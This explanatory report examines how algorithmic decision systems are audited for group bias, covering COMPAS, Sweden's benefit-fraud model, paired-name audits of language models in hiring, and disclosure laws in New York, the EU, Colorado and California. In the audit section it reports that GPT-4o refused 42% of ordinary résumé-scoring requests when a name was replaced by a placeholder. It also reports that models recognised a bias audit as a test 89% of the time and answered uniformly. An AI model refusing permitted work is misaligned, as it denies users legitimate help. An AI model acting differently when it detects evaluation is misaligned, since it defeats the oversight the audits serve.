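Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. Write PPV for the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffend, as in the third row. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (the first row), and FNR is the share of reoffenders with a low score (the second). Then

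FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 100 people, 100 × p × (1 − FNR) reoffend and have a higher-risk score. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people who have a higher-risk score but do not reoffend. Dividing the total number of these false positives by the 100 × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend. In both groups, 60% of people with a higher-risk score reoffend, and the tool gives 60% of reoffenders a higher-risk score.

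First group: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 40%

Second group: (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 27%

The false positive rates have to differ because the reoffending rates do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar conflict between calibration and balanced errors, and shows that a score can come close to meeting both only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups reoffend at almost the same rate.

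These proofs explain why the two sides could use the same data and each be right about its own measure. They don't show that COMPAS was fair. Some imbalance was unavoidable once Northpointe chose predictive parity, but that choice still needed a justification. The proofs also take the recorded reoffending rates as given. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference in the last row is a product of bias, and none of these measures can detect it.

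The journalists also made a mistake with their data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), they applied the two-year limit correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so they kept too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it does change the figures that Northpointe preferred.

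### A secret formula in court

ProPublica compared COMPAS's errors without needing its formula, but a defendant who wants to challenge a single score is in a worse position. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score, and Loomis asked for a new sentence. The state's Supreme Court had to decide whether this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. One ground for the claim was that the formula was a trade secret and defendants could not challenge it, according to a copy of the opinion from California Courts (2024).

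On 13 July 2016 the court unanimously ruled against Loomis. It held that judges may consider the scores within certain limits, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* by equivant, the company behind COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

The court had read about ProPublica's findings, and it required written warnings with every score. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that one warning concerns the tool's secrecy, and that the court noted Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population.

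The warnings may make judges more careful, but a judge told that a formula is secret still cannot check it. Loomis needed to know whether COMPAS was wrong about him, so figures on how often it is wrong about people in a group would not have helped him much either.

### Sweden's parental benefit checks

An organisation under audit may shape the sample it supplies. The best safeguard is to get data from another source, as journalists in Sweden did from a supervisory body.

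The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to score people who claimed a benefit for parents looking after sick children. Fraud investigators then examined those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* says that the agency refused a first request for information in October 2021 and almost every later one, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. As an experiment, the journalists asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency refused those too, calling them confidential. The journalists also went to court twice (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

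They then noticed that the agency's supervisor, the ISF, had examined the model in a 2018 report and concluded that it did not treat people equally. The ISF released the data behind its report, which was the same dataset the agency had refused to share.

The data covered 6,129 people whom the Swedish agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases made a much better audit possible, because an agency that investigates only the people its model flags can't learn how many of the others made mistakes. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women over 1.5 times as often.

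| Group, compared with its opposite | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people who made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Over 1.5 times as likely | Over 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People earning below the median | 2.97 times | Over 3 times |
| People without a university degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times |

A third measure, the share of flagged people who had actually made a mistake, gives a different result for most of these groups. Flagged people with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to have made a mistake as flagged people with a Swedish background, so by this measure the model was harder on those with a Swedish background. Measures conflicted in a similar way in the COMPAS dispute. Women, however, fared worse than men on all three measures. The model selected them more often, wrongly flagged them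 more often, and was slightly less often right when it flagged them.

The agency had designed its own fairness test, which the journalists obtained and applied to the data. In the first step, a group fails if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could make up almost 80% of those selected and still pass. Only people with higher education failed this step, because their share had halved. All the groups passed the second step, so the agency's test would have cleared the model.

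The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being selected more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. This is a weak defence when the investigation is itself a burden and can delay money a family needs.

Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. It closed the case that November because the welfare agency had since stopped using its AI model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data directly from employers.

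The journalists never obtained the code or the list of inputs. They could show whom the model wrongly flagged, but not whether it used sex directly, relied on a proxy or had learned from biased investigations. They also could not examine combinations of characteristics, such as foreign-born women, because the ISF had released a separate table for each characteristic, with no way to link them.

### Changing only the name

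In a paired test, auditors submit fictitious applications that are identical except for one trait, so no other difference between applicants can explain the result. Economists have long tested employers with applications that differ only in the name. In a 2004 American experiment, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A language model is much easier to test because it can assess thousands of applications without taking up any employer's time.

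In the audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. Only the pairs that receive different answers count towards the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

z = (953 − 443 − 1) ÷ √(953 + 443) = 13.6

With a hundredth of the sample, the same model might have split about ten to four, with a z-score of only 1.3. An employer that tests a few hundred pairs could easily miss a gap of this size.

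Other researchers have extended the method. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used Japanese names and the standard Japanese résumé format. Keita and colleagues changed several cues at once and asked about salaries. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested loan and medical triage decisions as well as hiring, and asked the same question in different formats.

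| Audit | Models | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model | GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points; nine later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0; four showed no significant gap |
| Gao and colleagues, gender | 13 of the same models | 48,048 pairs per model | GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points; ten later models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8; two showed no significant gap |
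| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o | 60 résumés, 43,200 requests | Women scored 0.16 higher on a ten-point scale |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests | No significant gap by race or gender |

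Most of these gaps are small, and in the hiring decisions of recent models they usually favour women and Black applicants. But the salary estimates favour men, so the bias an auditor finds can depend as much on the question asked as on the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found bias in both directions in the same models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and are now old. On average the models were more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, so an audit of hiring alone would have reported a bias against men, but most of the models offered women less money.

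Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap. However, when software replaced the name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

### How much depends on the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran took the most care over their method in their September 2026 audit. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To find out whether this reversal would appear in other fields, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles in each field and put 40 names on each profile. They had the models rate candidates from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions and rank candidates in groups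 of four.

The auditors had planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual standard of significance, one comparison in 20 will look like a real gap by chance, so 36 would produce about two false alarms. After correcting for this, the auditors found no significant gap. The closest result was an advantage for Black applicants of 0.05 points on the five-point rating scale.

Finding no bias is informative only if the test could have detected it, so the researchers planted artificial gaps in some of the rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. The results rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study for hiring rankings, but not for loans or triage.

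The order in which candidates were listed had an effect on their rankings at least comparable to that of race and gender. Being first in a group of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so position was not reliably more important. An audit that happened to list one group first more often could mistake the effect of list order for bias.

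The models also detected the test. When given one profile under four different names, they ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the four differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal ranks in this test are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat real applicants. The researchers got useful rankings only by mixing profiles of different quality, which hid the comparison between groups.

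In the researchers' own audit, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap, with a raw difference of 0.32 points. But the Black and white names in that part of the test were attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

Keita and colleagues faced a similar problem because they had added stereotyped descriptions. When the wording was otherwise identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised salary estimates in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. The wording of a job advertisement can also affect results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that six small models scored women lower when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive".

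Paired tests are still useful, but a clean result applies only to the prompt, format and cue that the auditor used. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found gaps only once the prompt became realistic. An employer should test the model with its own instructions and workflow, and plant a known gap to check that the test detects it.

Even a perfect paired test misses part of the problem because it keeps the rest of the résumé the same, while real applicants from different groups often differ in their colleges, jobs and writing. The Eightfold data no longer included names, yet some language models still selected certain groups much less often. A paired test of names would not have detected this gap. Selection rates revealed it, but they could not show whether the models had undervalued some candidates or correctly found fewer matches. An employer needs both methods, which is a reason to be cautious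 about legal requirements, such as New York City's, that centre on selection rates.

### The same outcomes, for different reasons

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example of deliberate discrimination that a calibration check would miss. An official detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30%. The reoffending rate is 20% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants. The official wants to detain only Black people, so he uses details such as prior arrests to score them but ignores those details when scoring white people.

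| | Score | Number of people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 20% | 100 | Release |
| Black defendants, low risk | 10% | 40 | Release |
| Black defendants, average risk | 20% | 40 | Release |
| Black defendants, high risk | 40% | 20 | Detain |

Every score is accurate on average. Of the 100 white defendants, 20 reoffend, as their score predicts, and the reoffending rate in each of the three risk bands for Black defendants also matches its score. The rule is also the same for everyone. But the official detains 20 Black defendants and no white ones, even though some white defendants would have scored above 30% if he had looked at their prior arrests.

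An outcome audit would find the unequal detention rates but could not establish their cause. The official may have deliberately discarded useful information about white defendants, or he may never have had it because the county kept poorer records on them, in which case the bias is inadvertent. The scores and decisions would be the same either way. The researchers knew of no organisation that had deliberately discarded information like this, and they concluded that an auditor has to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions. In this case, even inspecting the algorithm might reveal only that it uses less information for white people, so the auditor would still have to find out what information the official could have used and why he left it out.

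## What have disclosure and audit laws brought to light?

Auditors can only test the decisions and records they obtain. Several laws now require organisations to disclose information about their decision systems, but few require results broken down by group.

| Rule | What organisations must disclose | To whom | Results by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Summary of a yearly bias audit; notice of the tool's use | Public; candidates | Yes, by sex and race |
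| US mortgage reporting | Each application and its outcome | Regulators; public | Yes |
| US credit-refusal notices | Main reasons for the refusal | Applicant | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | How an automated decision used the person's data | Person who asks | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Technical documents; register entry; notice | Authorities; public; people affected | Partly, in the technical documents |
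| Colorado and California rules, from January 2027 | Notice; some details of the decision | People affected | No |
| Dutch and UK algorithm registers | Description of the system | Public | Not required |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

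The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit could have missed the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

The law also sets no pass mark. One example in *The Rules of the City of New York* is an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer that posted these results would comply with Local Law 144 and could keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

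Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit.

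For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since some may not use AI hiring tools, may have decided that their tools fall outside the law's definition, or may send notices by email. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

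The city did little to find out who was complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. DCWP agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

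Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a bigger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### What the published audits show

The most thorough study of the audits required by New York City's law on hiring algorithms is *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). The city keeps no central list, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

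In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, and all of these low ratios were in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This may be compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all audits in an earlier sample reported ratios above 0.8. In that sample, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, but they came from only 13 distinct reports, or about 30 ratios per report, so even a small share of low ratios could leave many reports with at least one.

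The law has made real disparities public, but an audit may reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and those employers may set different cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. One auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, and another test dataset produced equal selection rates for every group.

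Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but the ratios exclude them. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. It also assesses 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere in this range:

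lowest = (170 ÷ 640) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.51

highest = (420 ÷ 640) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 1.27

The people with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. But even if only 38 of the 250 were Black, the same share as among the other applicants, the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculations for the published audits. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data came from one group, and 28% if those people resembled the rest.

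Old audits can also be lost, because employers sometimes replaced them with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a public archive that keeps every version. They knew of no action that DCWP had taken to enforce the law.

### Reasons for refusing credit

An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to request them. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, and it remained in force after the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026. Lenders usually choose from standard phrases such as "length of employment". Companies that sell credit scores supply *reason codes*, numbers that stand for such phrases. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

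The commentary suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose, at the imaginary bank that refused Ana, applicants who scored 95, just under the cut-off of 100, have the averages below.

| Fact | Ana's points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's college | 15 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Large loan | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| High debts | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

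By this method, Ana's college comes first, although her debts added more points. The notice could give her a useful clue, but it might only read "college attended", because the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the bank had penalised her postcode instead, the notice might read "place of residence", which would look as ordinary as "length of residence".

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving applicants accurate reasons for denying credit. But each applicant sees only their own reasons, and nobody collects them, so they can't reveal a pattern across a group.

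Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report each application with its outcome and the applicant's race, sex and income, and the government publishes most of this data. In 2021 journalists at The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The public records omit credit scores, which the industry said could explain the gap. They also don't show whether software or a loan officer caused a refusal. Still, the journalists had a national record of outcomes to work from, and no such record exists for car loans or job applications.

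### The European right to an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 of the GDPR in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

The Court held that the company must explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, though a counterfactual explanation might be. If the company believes the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law can't bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

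The ruling makes explanations harder to avoid, and it could expose a direct penalty like the one in the Finnish credit case. But the woman has no right to other customers' results, and people can overcome this limit only by pooling what they learn. In 2018 the German project OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their records from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate them. Journalists found that some donors had poor ratings even though their records contained nothing negative. But the donors were volunteers, so the sample couldn't show how SCHUFA treats the population as a whole.

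The EU's AI Act should produce better evidence about how algorithmic systems treat different groups. It classes many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to check training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and document how accurate each system is for the groups it is meant to be used on. Public bodies and some private companies, including lenders, will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. People affected will get a notice, and most of these systems will appear in an EU database.

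The most useful documents will go to authorities rather than the public, and those responsible for fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, will be able to request them. The EU has postponed these disclosure duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. No bias has yet come to light through them, although the Swedish welfare agency cited the AI Act when it suspended its model.

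### Colorado drops prevention and keeps notices

Colorado's first AI law, passed in May 2024, never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) lists the main duties it would have imposed: risk-management programmes, yearly impact assessments, disclosures to consumers, and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 after opposition from industry. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

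The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains none of the original duties to prevent or assess discrimination.

| Duty of the organisation using the system | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Yes, within 90 days | No |
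| Tell people that it uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new explanations are also less detailed. After an unfavourable decision, people can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the statute doesn't require the organisation to give them to the applicant. A creditor can comply with the state law by using its federal refusal notice if that notice also meets the state's requirements.

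An organisation could therefore comply fully with SB 26-189 without comparing its results by group. The law also excludes advertising, so it would not apply to Facebook's skewed delivery of job advertisements. Its exemption for fraud prevention might also exclude a model like Rotterdam's. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the extra work in the first year, which they assumed would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

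The replacement may still help people who sue under existing discrimination law. For at least three years, organisations must keep the records needed to show that they complied, which may include the system's version history and changes made to reduce harm. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the organisation using the system. Holland & Knight (2026) also highlight a provision that voids contract clauses protecting a company from the cost of its own discriminatory acts, so a developer can't use such a clause to pass all the risk to an employer.

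### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not cover a bank's lending decisions if a loan officer reviewed each score, understood it, considered other relevant information and had the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law would still cover those decisions if the score affected the result.

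Covered businesses in California must disclose more. Before using an algorithmic decision system, they must describe the categories of personal information that affect its output and the role of any human reviewer. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

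Employers don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives them a reason to test for bias, because relying on it without testing would be risky, but they don't have to publish the results.

California's separate employment regulations are probably more useful to rejected applicants. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

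### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Much of the detail in Colorado depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. His office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October.

Business groups consider the draft too demanding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to the presumption that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer might have reached that result independently. That is a fair point about any single decision, but organisations can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and experiments have found that people often follow biased advice.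 Without some presumption, a company could escape the law by having an employee approve every score.

The Chamber also objects to naming every data source, including data brokers, and to giving people their scores, which it fears could help someone reconstruct the model. Access to scores is one of the few parts of the draft that could help expose group bias, because applicants could pool their scores as SCHUFA's customers did. The draft would require some responses within 15 days, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also want more time. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise isn't binding.

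The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that many of its provisions would let organisations avoid responsibility for harm. Even a stricter version would probably leave the largest gap, because the attorney general can clarify the statute but can't easily restore duties that the legislature removed.

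Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* by Scace (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could also delay the replacement law. In October the case was ongoing and enforcement was still suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* by Mills (2026).

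### Public registers and a court order for code

Some governments list their own algorithms publicly. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

The UK introduced a standard form for describing public algorithms in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. By January 2025 departments and other bodies had published 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026), and its March 2026 list was the longest so far.

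A register can help journalists choose which systems to investigate, but it's of little use for systems that nobody enters. The UK form also has questions about risks and performance but doesn't require a table of results by group. The clearest evidence of bias in a British benefits model came from a freedom of information request. In 2024 the charity Public Law Project obtained the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis of a model that flags suspicious claims for benefit advances. The department had found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It said that a person always made the final decision and had kept using the model, which was tolerated bias if the differences were unjustified.

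In Spain, the transparency group Civio fought for seven years to see the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found that the program denied the discount to some people who were entitled to it, including widows with pensions. The government refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and connected access to the code with citizens' ability to check how the state makes decisions.

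Access to the code is useful for a program like BOSCO because it applies rules set by law, so a reader can compare the code with the law. Code for a model that learns from data would reveal less. Civio had identified the errors before it won access to the code, but the ruling could help others find out why such errors occur. It also weakens the argument that public bodies can keep software secret just because they own it.

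### What led to the discoveries

Local Law 144 is the only law written specifically for automated decisions that has produced a substantial public record of group disparities, and that record rarely shows which employer or practice caused them. People learn from notices, registers and explanations that a system exists or why it refused them, but none of the best-known cases of group bias came to light that way.

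Public-records laws, which are older and more general, have revealed more. Journalists used them to investigate COMPAS and the welfare models in Rotterdam and Sweden. These laws let someone looking for bias choose what to request, whereas a notice contains only what legislators thought to require. But the process was slow in both Rotterdam and Sweden.

Public-records laws generally don't apply to private companies. Bias in their systems came to light through a hospital's records (Impact Pro), advertisements that researchers bought (Facebook), an applicant who applied twice (iTutorGroup) and a state investigation (Earnest). Comparing the new laws with these methods is somewhat unfair to the laws, since several have not taken effect and nobody can count the biased tools that employers abandoned to avoid an audit. But a lawsuit may still be the best way to get internal evidence about a private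 hiring system. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* can ask the court to make the company disclose its own bias tests, which a rejected candidate would never find in a notice.
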